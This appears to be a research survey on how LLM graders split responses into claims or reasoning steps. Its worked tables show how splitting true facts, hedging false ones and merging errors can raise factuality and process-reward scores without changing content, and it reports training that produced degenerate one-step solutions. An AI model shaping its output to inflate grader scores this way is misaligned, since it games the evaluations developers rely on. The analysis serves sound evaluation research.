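# How the form of a response shapes the way an LLM grader splits it into claims or steps

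## How an LLM grader splits a response into units and scores them

Developers of large language models often use other language models to grade their models' responses. Most long responses are partly right and partly wrong, so a single verdict on the whole response is not very useful. Many graders therefore split a response into small units, judge each one separately and combine the verdicts into a score. The units are either claims, which are short factual statements that a checker can look up, or steps, which are segments of a worked solution or a reasoning trace. The part of the grader that splits the response is called the decomposer. It can be a prompted language model or a line of code that cuts at every blank line.

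The model or person writing a response, usually a model, chooses the form of the text that the decomposer splits. The writer can put the same four facts in a bulleted list or one long sentence, include or omit "reportedly", and state the facts once or three times. These choices can change how many units the decomposer finds, where their boundaries fall and what it leaves out. Steering is any such effect. It matters because developers use the resulting scores to rank and train models, and under most common scoring rules a response can gain or lose points without any change in what it asserts.

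### Claims

The standard design for claims comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked language models for short biographies and checked the results against Wikipedia. They went below the level of the sentence because sentences are mixed: ChatGPT packed 4.4 facts into an average sentence, and in 40% of its sentences Wikipedia supported some of the facts and not others. Their grader first cuts the biography into sentences. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, then breaks each sentence into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. Another model retrieves Wikipedia passages and judges every claim true or false. For a response y, the score is

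f(y) = (claims that the knowledge source supports) / (all claims that the decomposer extracted).

This fraction, f, is factual precision. A model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it answers, excluding refusals. When people checked the facts, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, uses the same two stages and fraction.

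Min and colleagues state that the fraction assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every claim has equal weight. Equal weight makes it possible to steer the score, because a fact counts once for each unit it occupies.

In one of their annotated examples, a model writes that Ylona Garcia appeared in three television programmes, *ASAP* (with its full title in brackets) and two others. The decomposition has eight claims, including three that state only that something is a TV show and one that spells out the abbreviation. The annotators marked four claims as supported, two as unsupported and two as irrelevant. Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, so the sentence scores 4/8, although it is right about only one of the three programmes she is said to have appeared in.

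A response has no settled number of facts for the decomposer to recover. The human experts who revised InstructGPT's claims split them in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. Min and colleagues still judged the model's output close enough to human work to use it unrevised in the automatic version.

### Steps

Graders of reasoning score individual steps. A process reward model (PRM) takes a problem x and the solution so far, s₁ to sₜ, and returns a score for the latest step. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write this score as rₜ = σ(f(x, s₁:ₜ)), where f is the trained model and σ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. Some PRMs first write a critique of the step, then calculate the score from the relative probability of "yes" and "no". The training labels can come from people. For example, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*,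 trained their PRM on PRM800K, a dataset in which human annotators marked whether each step was correct.

That formula assumes the solution is already divided into steps. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) instead defines a PRM as a function that maps a whole solution to a sequence of pairs, each containing a segment of the text and its reward. Under this definition, the grader both splits the solution and scores the segments, and a model that gives one grade to the entire solution is the case with a single segment.

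### Who sets the boundaries

The simplest decomposer is a text rule. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) splits reasoning into sentences and has a separate model check each one against the source context. A prompt in *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), a test set for PRMs, presents the solution as numbered paragraphs. Because rules like these start a new unit at a full stop or a blank line, whatever the surrounding words mean, the writer of a response can control exactly where the boundaries fall.

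A language model can do the splitting instead. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), the grader's planning stage prompts a model to break the solution into its main steps before any checking starts. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) has a model extract claims from one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after it for context. The context lets the model decontextualize each claim, replacing "he" or "the film" with a name so that a checker can understand the claim without the surrounding text. The writer of a response can influence how such a model splits it only indirectly. Punctuation and layout may affect the split, but finding out by how much takes an experiment, because the effect can't be determined from the prompt.

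In some set-ups, whoever writes the response also splits it into steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) prompts the solver for clear, numbered steps in step tags, and a verifier model then grades those steps. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) includes verifier prompts for solutions that have one step on each line or tags around each step.

Graders in practice combine these methods. FActScore has InstructGPT split one sentence at a time, so it cannot merge content from two sentences. Zheng and colleagues also describe AdaptiveStep, which divides reasoning into steps according to the model's confidence. A response's writer has less control over those divisions than over ones made at blank lines.

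### Combining the verdicts

Let n be the number of units and k the number that pass. FActScore uses the mean, k/n. *PRISM* (2026) applies a version of this mean to steps, giving partial credit for neutral ones, but then fits the result into a band that depends on whether the final answer is right. The score stays below 0.3 if the answer is wrong, however clean the steps look, and is at least 0.5 if it is right. Changing the step count can therefore move a solution's score only within its band.

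The sum, r₁ + … + rₙ, is the usual choice in reinforcement learning, where the value of a step is the expected total of the rewards from that step onwards, with later rewards discounted. Cheng and colleagues observe that the possible range of that total grows with the number of steps.

The minimum, min(r₁, …, rₙ), gives the whole solution the score of its worst step. Cheng and colleagues report that earlier work typically uses the minimum at test time, when a PRM picks the best of several solutions. With pass/fail verdicts, the minimum is an "all correct" rule that gives 1 if every unit passes and 0 otherwise. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gets the same rule by multiplying the binary step scores, since it treats a single wrong step as invalidating the whole path. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the probabilities that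 the steps are correct.

Claim graders have a different problem, which is that a mean favours short answers. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its FActScore by stating fewer facts, and they recommend reporting the number of facts alongside. SAFE, a grader that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts length into the score itself with a measure called F1@K. Song and colleagues adopt it and write it out. With S for the number of supported claims,

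P = S/n,  R = min(S/K, 1),  F1@K = 2PR/(P + R),

and the score is 0 when S is 0. P is factual precision. R stands in for recall: it rises with each supported claim until there are K of them. Below that ceiling the formula simplifies to 2S/(n + K), and one more supported claim, which adds 1 to both S and n, always raises it. The measure has no way of telling whether the extra claim came from new information or from a finer cut of the old.

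Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that their decomposer extracts from the responses in a domain. If every model doubled its claims by writing in smaller pieces, K would double too and no model's score would rise. Splitting raises a response's score only if the response is split more than those it is compared with.

### The same facts, cut differently

A constructed example can show the size of these effects, though it is only arithmetic and doesn't measure any grader. Suppose a biography of Marie Curie states that she was born in Warsaw in 1867, shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911, and died in 1944. The last fact is wrong, because she died in 1934. If the decomposer returns one unit per fact, three of the four units pass.

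The true facts also split into smaller units. The fact about her birth contains a place and a year, the one about the physics prize contains the prize, the year and the fact that she shared it, and the one about the chemistry prize contains the prize and the year. This makes seven true units and one false one. If the text instead said "she may have died in 1944", a decomposer that skips uncertain statements would return only the three true facts. A single unit might also state that she won the chemistry prize in 1911 and died in 1944. Song and colleagues count a claim as supported only if all its parts are, so that unit would fail even though half of it is true.

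The last two rows of the table use a different biography with two true claims and two false ones. The value K = 6 is arbitrary. The sum adds 1 for each unit that passes and 0 for each that fails.

| How the text falls into units | Mean k/n | Sum | F1@6 | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three true, one false, four units | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3 | 0.60 | 0 |
| True facts split into seven units | 7/8 = 0.88 | 7 | 0.93 | 0 |
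| False fact hedged, not extracted | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3 | 0.67 | 1 |
| False fact merged with a true one | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Two true, two false, four units | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The two false facts merged | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2 | 0.44 | 0 |

When the score is the mean over units, it is higher if the split spreads true facts over many units and puts false ones into few. Merging a true fact with a false one lowers the score, while merging two false ones raises it. For a response with t elementary true facts and at least one false one, the mean can range from 0, when everything is in one unit, to t/(t + 1), when each true fact has its own unit and all the false ones share another, provided the decomposer omits nothing.

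The recall term changes which tactic raises the score most. Hedging the false fact raises the mean to a perfect 1.00, while splitting adds only 0.13. With F1@6, splitting helps more because it takes the response past K claims, while hedging leaves it three short. So a correction that stops short answers from winning also increases the reward for every extra unit.

Each error lowers the score less in a long answer, even when the error concerns the main point. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, took model answers and falsified the piece of information that mattered most for the question. Answers to questions with a single correct reply contained about 22 claims on average, and FActScore fell by only about 5 to 7% when the key fact was wrong. Each claim has a weight of 1/n, so the penalty for an error depends on how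 many claims the decomposer produces.

### When the cut makes no difference

The "all correct" column changes only when a false fact drops out of the list. Suppose a response asserts N elementary facts, and a unit counts as correct when every fact in it is true. Then all the units are correct exactly when all N facts are true, so splitting or merging units doesn't change the result. Repeating a fact doesn't change it either, because a second copy of a true fact is still true.

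The argument holds only if the grader judges units of every size accurately, and if the units together contain everything the response asserts and nothing else.

Verdicts on individual units are less accurate than overall scores. Min and colleagues' best estimates of a model's overall score came within 2 percentage points of the human figure. But when their verifiers had to identify unsupported claims in a set that human experts had already cleaned up, the best F1 score was 87.5 out of 100 on InstructGPT's biographies and 65.8 on PerplexityAI's. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel in an average, but under a rule that requires every unit to be correct, one false alarm fails the whole response. The number of units therefore affects the result. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of true units, independently of one another, a flawless biography passes about 49% of the time when split into 35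 units and about 78% of the time when split into 12 larger ones.

Larger units may not always help, because the error rate is likely to change with unit size. Song and colleagues found that checks on long, complex claims can fail because the search does not find the right documents.

Multiplying step probabilities causes a similar problem. Five steps at 0.95 each give a product of 0.77, and ten give 0.60. A perfectly consistent grader would avoid this because it would give a merged step the probability that both halves are correct. Training a grader on labels for one set of step boundaries does not guarantee this consistency.

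Decomposers often omit material, sometimes deliberately. Song and colleagues' decomposer skips advice, opinion and fiction, on the reasonable view that nobody can verify them, and they report that SAFE's relevance check also removes verifiable claims. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) compared several decomposers with their own manual breakdown of two sentences and found that all of them missed something. Decomposers can also add material. One that they tested, which starts from a grammatical parse, turned a sentence about John Nash's bachelor's and master's degrees into the claim that "the bachelor possessed a master's degree". If a response passes only when every claim is correct, one invented claim like this makes an error-free response fail.

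The strict rule, which gives a response zero for any unsupported claim, also suits factual text poorly because it hides differences in accuracy. In Min and colleagues' opening illustration, one response has a factual precision of 66.7% and another 10.0%, but both would score zero. Such severity may be right for a proof, where later steps rest on earlier ones, but a wrong date of death does not undermine a correct place of birth. As a compromise, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues have a model label the claims that are vital to the question, and the grader flags the response if any of those lacks support. This makes the score somewhat less sensitive to how the response is split, but it now also depends on whether a vital false claim is extracted and labeled as vital.

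### Changing the decomposer and changing the text

A grader splits a text into units, judges each unit, and combines the judgments into a score, which can be written as combine(judge(split(text))). Researchers have often changed the splitting method while keeping the text fixed, and the score changes. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner et al.) reports averages from 20.2 to 43.5 claims per biography for the same biographies, depending on the splitting method. These experiments measure how much a score depends on the choice of grader. Steering instead changes the form of the text while the grader stays fixed.

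Evidence that splitting a response differently can change its score is only part of the case that the response's form affects its score. The case also requires evidence that a different layout or phrasing changes the split. This is true by construction when a text rule or markers in the response determine the split. When a language model does the splitting, this effect has to be tested by varying the layout or phrasing while holding the content constant.

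Comparing different models cannot show whether form alone affects the score, because their responses may also differ in content. In Min and colleagues' data, the 7-billion-parameter versions of two open models, Vicuna and Alpaca, both score around 40%, but Vicuna's biographies yield 45.6 claims on average and Alpaca's yield 17.4. F1@K would score Vicuna much higher, but Vicuna's biographies may contain more information, in which case it would deserve the higher score. Adding a hedge also changes the content slightly, since "she may have died in 1944" commits the writer to less than "she died in 1944", so some of the resulting gain in score is fair.

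A response's form can affect its score without any intent to influence the grader. The title in brackets in the Ylona Garcia response became a supported claim regardless of why the model included it, and *ScalePRM*'s solver writes numbered steps because the prompt tells it to. In one test, Cheng and colleagues had a PRM choose the best of 1,024 solutions to each problem. If a scoring rule happens to favour a certain way of breaking up a solution, choosing among that many candidates will tend to find it, even without training. Training on step rewards pushes harder in the same direction, and in their experiments it sometimes produced solutions with a single step or none.

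## Lists, sentence breaks and tables in claim extraction

Many claim graders, like FActScore and VERISCORE, give a language model one sentence at a time. A fixed rule usually splits the response into sentences at punctuation and line breaks, so the layout of the response determines which words reach the model together.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a claim extractor from Microsoft Research that takes a question and an answer. Claimify splits the answer into sentences with NLTK, a standard Python library for language processing, and joins any sentence of fewer than five characters to the next one. A language model then handles each sentence in three stages. The model removes anything that can't be verified, clears up ambiguous wording (or drops the sentence if it can't), and writes the rest as claims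 that make sense on their own.

### One passage in four layouts

A constructed passage can show what the cutting rule does. As a single sentence, it reads: "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969 under Neil Armstrong, Apollo 12 in November 1969 under Pete Conrad, and Apollo 14 in February 1971 under Alan Shepard." The passage contains six facts: the landing month and the commander of each mission.

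The writer could also use six short sentences, two for each mission, such as "Apollo 14 landed there in February 1971. Its commander was Alan Shepard." A list version has the heading "Moon landings", the lead-in line "These Apollo missions landed on the Moon:" and three bullets such as "Apollo 14: February 1971, Alan Shepard". A table version, in the Markdown format that chatbots use, has a header row, a row of dashes and one row for each mission.

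| Layout | Pieces if the rule ignores line breaks | Pieces if it cuts at line breaks first | Text about Apollo 14 in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long sentence | 1 | 1 | A phrase without a verb, in the same piece as the verb it needs |
| Six short sentences | 6 | 6 | Two full sentences, with "there" and "its" |
| Heading, lead-in, three bullets | 1 | 5 | "Apollo 14: February 1971, Alan Shepard" |
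| Table | 1 | 5 | Three cells without their column names |

The counts assume that the bullets and cells contain no full stops. If the writer ends each bullet with one, a rule that ignores line breaks returns three pieces, and the heading and lead-in stay attached only to the first bullet.

These are pieces of text, not claims. A capable model could extract the same six claims from every layout, but some layouts take more work than others.

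When a long sentence contains several claims, the model may not separate them all. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner and colleagues ran several decomposers on a sentence saying that Alfred Hitchcock's films "captivate and inspire audiences and filmmakers alike". Only two of the methods always separated "captivate" from "inspire", and none produced all four combinations of verb and audience. Four short sentences would probably have yielded more claims, but Wanner and colleagues did not test this.

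When sentences are short, the writer has already done most of the splitting. The model only has to replace "there" and "its" with names, and it needs the previous sentence to do that.

Because the bullets have no verb, "February 1971" could be when Apollo 14 launched, landed or returned. If the model takes it for the launch date, it turns a true bullet into a false claim, because Apollo 14 launched on 31 January. The same mistake would go unnoticed for Apollo 11 and 12, which each launched and landed within one month. Table rows have the same weakness, since the column names are in a separate piece of text. Rewriting tables as sentences before extraction is one possible defense.

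### How splitting rules treat structure

Many of the 396 Microsoft Copilot answers in Metropolitansky and Larson's data had bullets without closing punctuation, and NLTK would have returned a whole list as one sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore split the answers at every line break before applying the sentence rule to each line. This gave 6,490 "sentences", many of which were not grammatical sentences.

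*ReGround* (Basch, Qu and Gurevych, 2026) uses its own splitter, written for peer reviews and authors' replies because standard tools often failed on such text. The splitter forces a boundary at every list item, heading, block quote and blank line. When text follows a heading such as "Strengths:" on the same line, it cuts after the colon. Other rules prevent false boundaries, for example after "Fig." or the "1." that opens a numbered item. The boundary rules listed in the paper do not mention table rows, so a table without full stops would stay in one piece.

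Basch and colleagues built this splitter to prepare a dataset, not to grade anything. In a grader, though, rules like these would let the writer reliably create a new unit by starting a new bullet.

Forcing a boundary at every bullet fixes lists but produces more fragments. *BoundRL* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) names tables, code and placeholders as other elements that break sentence-based splitting, and measures the problem on prompts written for language models. Human annotators divided the prompts into segments such as instructions, examples and context. Li and colleagues then tested an idealised segmenter that could cut only at sentence boundaries but gave each sentence the label of the human segment it overlapped most.

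This segmenter assigned most of the text to the right category, with character-level F1 scores of 90.3 out of 100 on synthetic prompts and 92.2 on real ones. When a segment had to match the human one exactly, the scores fell to 2.7 and 5.2. Exact matching is a harsh test, because one extra word counts as a miss, but the segmenter almost never found the right edges even with access to the right labels. The experiment did not count claims. Its prompts were also full of code and JSON, so ordinary answers with a few bullets would cause less trouble.

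### List items without their lead-in

Metropolitansky and Larson discuss the bullet "Investing in renewable energy sources." It can be verified if it describes something a particular company has done, but not if it recommends something businesses should do. The line that introduces the list would show which is meant, but the model may not receive that line.

If each bullet is one sentence and the model receives the w sentences before the one it is working on, it receives the lead-in for the kth bullet only if k ≤ w. Song and colleagues' VERISCORE includes three preceding sentences, so the model doesn't receive the lead-in from the fourth bullet onwards. Claimify as tested includes five, so the same happens from the sixth bullet. If every bullet has two sentences, no sentence from the third bullet onwards comes with the lead-in in VERISCORE, and none from the fourth onwards in Claimify. Two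 bullets with the same wording can therefore be treated differently because of their position in the list.

Some extractors define context in ways that suit lists even less. One extractor in Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison uses the surrounding paragraph as context and treats every line break as the end of a paragraph, so a bullet's only context is the bullet itself.

Giving the extractor more context is a partial remedy. Claimify can pass the headings above a sentence to the model, and Metropolitansky and Larson made sure that every extractor they tested received the user's question. The question "Which Apollo missions landed on the Moon, and when?" would be enough to interpret "Apollo 14: February 1971", but "Tell me about Apollo" would not.

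Human readers can easily fill in what a fragment in a list leaves out. In their guidelines for annotators, Metropolitansky and Larson count an item with the name "John Smith" in bold, a colon and a description without a verb as a factual claim about John Smith. They also tell annotators that a line which only introduces a list usually contains no factual claim. Annotators could follow both instructions because they had the full answer in front of them.

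When the researchers later filtered their data, they marked 8% of the sentences as invalid, including list introductions, bibliographic references, questions and fragments such as "Monitoring the conservation status of species that are at risk of extinction". They don't report how many came from lists. They also print six sentences that Claimify dropped as ambiguous, and five of them are list items. They chose these six as illustrations, so the examples don't show what share of ambiguous sentences are list items. One item, "The announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018", is ambiguous because Taniguchi could have made either the announcement or the project. In a full sentence, the choice of subject would probably have made this clear.

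A decomposer can also produce such fragments from ordinary prose. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) shows how the FActScore prompt splits a sentence about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. The sentence says that the aircraft's success will depend on several factors, including its performance in combat, and one of the resulting claims is "One factor is its performance in combat situations." The writer had kept the item with its lead-in, but the decomposer separated them, so a checker who has only this claim cannot tell what it is a factor in or what "its" refers to.

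### Restoring the missing context

Decontextualization is meant to repair this damage, and extractors do it at different points. SAFE splits each sentence without any context, then rewrites the claims in a second step with the entire answer available. Claimify adds context as it writes the claims and often puts inferred words in square brackets so a checker can identify them, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

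Adding context can change the score a great deal, as Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, show with a biography of the film director Quentin Tarantino. It includes the false sentence "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema." Their illustration works through three ways of handling that sentence:

- If the decomposer only splits it, two of the three claims pass ("He was a director" and one about his influence), while the one about the 1930s fails.
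- If it splits the sentence and then adds context, "1930s" enters all three claims, and all three fail.
- If it adds context before splitting, the result is four claims, of which three pass. The extra one states that Tarantino is an American filmmaker, which the added context supplied.

The same sentence therefore scores 2/3, 0/3 or 3/4. In the third case, another sentence also produces the claim that he is an American filmmaker, so the biography gets credit for it twice.

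Adding context raised scores on real biographies, although the illustration suggests it might lower them. Wanner and colleagues took biographies from 12 language models, averaging about 43.5 claims each, and computed FActScore on the bare claims and on decontextualized versions of them. The average rose from 33.0% to 46.0%, with the same biographies and the same number of claims. Presumably, many bare claims had failed because the checker could not tell whom "he" referred to. The higher figure is not necessarily more accurate, since true context can also help a doubtful claim pass.

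Their remedy, DnDScore, gives the verifier both versions of a claim and asks it to judge only the bare claim, using the longer version to understand it. This gave a score of 46.4% on those biographies. The score still depended on the context, and was 41.5% when the original sentence was used instead of the longer version.

The implication for layout is indirect. A response that repeats "Apollo 14" in every sentence has more sentences that can be understood on their own than one that uses "it", though both assert the same facts. If the grader decontextualizes the claims correctly, replacing "it" with "Apollo 14", the two responses should get the same score. If the grader skips this step, the repetitive version could score higher.

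Metropolitansky and Larson tested decontextualization by its effect on verdicts. They had a model write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence for each version separately, and compared the two verdicts. One of their examples is the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. The claim looks complete, but a search could turn up his opposition to regulation in some other field.

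Across four extractors and two search set-ups, between 11.5% and 13.5% of claims got opposite verdicts in the two versions, which differed in how much context the extractor had included. These figures exclude claims that were invalid or that their source sentences did not support. Some of the reversals may come from the searches, which can return different pages for two wordings of the same claim.

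Restored context can also be wrong. Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed an answer that listed medical advances. Its bullet on digital health mentioned telemedicine and health apps, then discussed "these technologies", and the extracted claim connected that phrase to the wrong technologies. When every bullet in a list introduces its own topic, such a phrase could refer to many things nearby.

### The same text through different decomposers

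The clearest numbers come from experiments that hold the responses fixed and change the decomposer. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner and colleagues ran seven decomposer settings on the same biographies, 500 from each of 12 models. Six of the settings gave average FActScores between 33.0% and 35.3%, while the parse-based method that garbled the sentence about John Nash's degrees gave 24.1%.

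Within that narrower range, the settings with the fewest and the most claims per biography (20.2 and 43.5) both gave an average of 33.0%. A mean score can therefore stay the same while the claim count doubles, but a score that also rewards the number of supported claims, such as F1@K with a fixed K, would change.

The decomposer can also affect how models rank. GPT-4 comes first under six of the settings but third under the parse-based one, behind ChatGPT and the largest Alpaca model. About 17% of the claims that the parse-based method extracted from GPT-4's biographies had no support in the original sentence, compared with about 6% for Alpaca's. Writing style may explain part of the gap, although the biographies also differ in content.

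Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other extractors on their Copilot answers. All four used GPT-4o and started from the same split into sentences. DnD, the method from the DnDScore work, splits and decontextualizes in a single step. The filtered column leaves out invalid claims, claims that the source sentence and its context do not support, and claims from sentences that are invalid or in which human annotators found nothing factual.

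| Extractor | All claims | After filtering | Sentences that yielded a claim | Claims per such sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,533 | 11,350 | 58.3% | 3.31 |
| DnD | 29,036 | 16,263 | 96.5% | 4.64 |
| SAFE | 24,185 | 15,020 | 98.7% | 3.78 |
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 7,158 | 40.4% | 2.85 |

DnD extracts almost four times as many claims as VeriScore before filtering and a little over twice as many after. Filtering removes 44% of DnD's claims and 38% of SAFE's, but only 9% of Claimify's and 4% of VeriScore's. Much of the difference in claim counts therefore comes from sentences that some extractors skip. VeriScore, for example, skips content it classifies as unverifiable.

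The annotators found a factual claim in about 63% of sentences, while DnD and SAFE extracted something from nearly all of them. Neither prompt has instructions for sentences with no factual content. When the rule cuts at line breaks, headings and lead-in lines count as sentences too. DnD and SAFE probably extract a claim from each of these lines, while VeriScore may well extract none. A vague claim from such a line, such as "Some Apollo missions landed on the Moon", is easy to support.

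A bulleted answer probably yields a different number of claims than the same answer in prose, but this is an inference. The studies compare decomposers, and none of them counts the claims extracted from one response written in several layouts. Their results therefore don't show how large the difference is or which layout yields more claims.

The reward used to train a decomposer can also favor some ways of splitting a response over others. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) proposes three measures of a good decomposition and uses their sum as a reward. Completeness measures whether the claims together cover the original text, and correctness is the share of claims that the text supports. The third measure, semantic entropy, groups overlapping claims and calculates −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the share of claims in group C. For n claims that don't overlap, this equals log n, which is about 1.4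 for four claims and 2.1 for eight. The other two measures can't exceed 1. The reward discourages repetition, as Huang intends, but it also keeps rising as the decomposer divides the content more finely. A decomposer trained on it might therefore split more often at any extra boundaries in the layout.

### Unit size and the accuracy of verdicts

If layout changes the size of the units, it can also change how accurately the grader judges them. Hu and colleagues measured how splitting affects accuracy. In their pipeline, GPT-4o-mini splits a text into claims, a verifier scores each claim between 0 and 1, and the text as a whole counts as supported if the harmonic mean of the scores is above 0.5.

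The three splitting prompts come from VeriScore, FActScore and WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50. The texts come from WiCE, where they are about 34 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and from FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers of about 67 tokens. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained to check a statement against evidence.

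| Splitting prompt | WiCE: claims per text | WiCE: AlignScore | WiCE: MiniCheck | FELM: claims per text | FELM: MiniCheck | FELM: GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 1 | 54.8 | 80.0 | 1 | 56.8 | 65.3 |
| VeriScore | 2.6 | 52.2 | 74.7 | 5.1 | 59.0 | 67.3 |
| WiCE | 3.1 | 56.3 | 76.8 | 5.4 | 58.8 | 64.4 |
| FActScore | 3.9 | 56.9 | 71.1 | 8.7 | 56.3 | 57.9 |

On the Wikipedia claims, the finest split lowers MiniCheck's score by almost nine points and raises the score of AlignScore, the weaker verifier, by about two. On the ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini does slightly better with VeriScore's claims than without splitting, but much worse with FActScore's. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Smaller claims are easier to check, which helps a weak verifier most, but each extra claim adds another chance of a bad search result or a faulty split.

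The number of claims does not fully explain the differences in performance. On the Wikipedia texts, VeriScore's prompt yields the fewest claims but does worse than WiCE's with both verifiers. Hu and colleagues found that VeriScore's prompt tends to leave out context, while FActScore's tends to produce redundant fragments. When they had a model criticise and revise FActScore's claims for the ChatGPT answers, accuracy with GPT-4o-mini as verifier rose from 57.9 to 67.0, slightly above the 65.3 it scored without any splitting.

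Turning a paragraph into bullets may thus make a grader more or less accurate, depending on the verifier. The number of claims also affects the result when the grader combines their scores with a harmonic mean. If four claims score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, the mean is about 0.35 and the text fails. If the supported content is split into ten claims instead of four, the mean rises to 0.52 and the text passes with the same error in it. This example is hypothetical and assumes that the smaller claims score as well as the larger ones.

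### Whether a stronger model would ignore the layout

A strong model that reads the whole response might extract the same claims from every layout, because it could connect each bullet to its lead-in and each table cell to its column. Some extractors already analyse an entire answer at once. Metropolitansky and Larson excluded them from their comparison because they wanted methods that handle sentences one by one.

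A better model helps a sentence-first pipeline only up to a point, because it can't use a lead-in it never receives. Giving the model the whole answer removes that limit, but the evidence that this is enough is mixed. SAFE has the whole answer available when it decontextualizes claims, while VeriScore has at most four neighbouring sentences. In the test that compared verdicts with and without full context, the verdict changed for 12.5% or 13.0% of SAFE's claims, depending on the search set-up, and for 11.9% or 12.6% of VeriScore's. With GPT-4o used for both, SAFE's wider context made no visible difference. However, SAFE splits each sentence before it consults the rest of the answer, so a model that had the full text from the start might do better.

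Li and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 entire prompts to divide into segments. In its better setting, it reached exact-match F1 scores of 22.8 on the synthetic prompts and 18.3 on the real ones. The idealised segmenter that could cut only at sentence boundaries scored 2.7 and 5.2, so removing the sentence rule helps. But a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, which Li and colleagues had trained on thousands of annotated prompts, reached 77.3 and 47.3. It had learned from training what these annotators count as a segment, while Claude had only a description and an example. The gap therefore reflects knowledge of the annotators' convention as much as ability. Current models are also considerably stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o.

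How finely to split text into claims is also a matter of convention, however capable the model is. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but one could also extract "California exists". Since no single level of detail is correct, a model has to choose one from the cues it has, and three bullets are an obvious cue for three claims. Layout could therefore plausibly affect the claim count even for an excellent model, though these studies don't test this.

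The examples in the prompt are another such cue. Wanner and colleagues found that two prompts with different instructions but the same worked examples gave almost the same claims, while a prompt with more finely split examples gave far more. Developers therefore have some control, because they can include examples that show how to split lists and tables. The form of a response could also steer the split through these examples. FActScore's prompt includes one worked example that the grader selects for its similarity to the sentence being split, so changing the sentence's form could bring in a different example. The effect may be small, because when Wanner and colleagues cut the fixed examples from seven to one, the count rose by only 1.3 claims per biography.

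A direct test would take little effort. Researchers could take responses with a known list of facts, write each one as a long sentence, short sentences, bullets and a table, and run the same decomposer several times on each version to see how much the count varies by chance. They would also need to match the claims to the list of facts, because two layouts could both give six claims even if one had lost a fact and repeated another.

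## Hedged, conditional and vague statements that yield no claims

A decomposer can receive a whole sentence with all its context and still extract no claims from it. Many extractors skip text they classify as uncheckable, often based on wording such as "could" or "if", a recommendation, or a phrase too vague to look up. Such wording is common in medical answers because careful doctors rarely state a diagnosis or prognosis as certain.

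### The same medical answers through three extractors

*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) tested claim extraction on two sets of medical answers. The first, AskDocsAI, is based on doctors' replies to 300 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer the public. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, rewrote each reply to explain unclear terms and add sympathy without adding medical advice. The second set, PUMA, has 10,067 answers that ordinary users wrote on Yahoo! Answers, many of them short and full of slang.

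They ran three extractors on the same answers: FActScore's prompt, VeriScore, and a prompt of their own called MedScore.

| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AskDocsAI: claims per response | 28.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| AskDocsAI: responses with no claims | 0% | 0% | 14.7% |
| PUMA: claims per answer | 13.3 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| PUMA: answers with no claims | 0% | 10.1% | 53.7% |

GPT-4o-mini ran the FActScore and MedScore prompts, while VeriScore's results on AskDocsAI came from a smaller model fine-tuned for extraction. Some of the difference may therefore come from the models rather than their instructions.

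A higher claim count is not necessarily better. Two annotators checked every claim extracted from three of the AskDocsAI responses. They judged 14 of FActScore's 75 claims valid, 28 of MedScore's 39, and 9 of VeriScore's 10. FActScore's invalid claims included fragments of conversation, such as "I spoke to your doctor." VeriScore found only about a third as many valid claims as MedScore. The sample is tiny, but the pattern fits the averages for the whole set.

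FActScore's prompt handles conditions badly. From a response stating that the doctors may recommend a specialist if the tests are rare or uncommon, it produces claims including "The tests are rare" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist." The first states the condition as fact, and the second keeps the "may" but drops the "if". The annotators marked 17 of FActScore's 75 claims as incomplete, meaning that a condition or modifier was missing, compared with 4 of MedScore's and none of VeriScore's. That category covers more than hedges, so it gives only a rough idea of how often extraction drops them.

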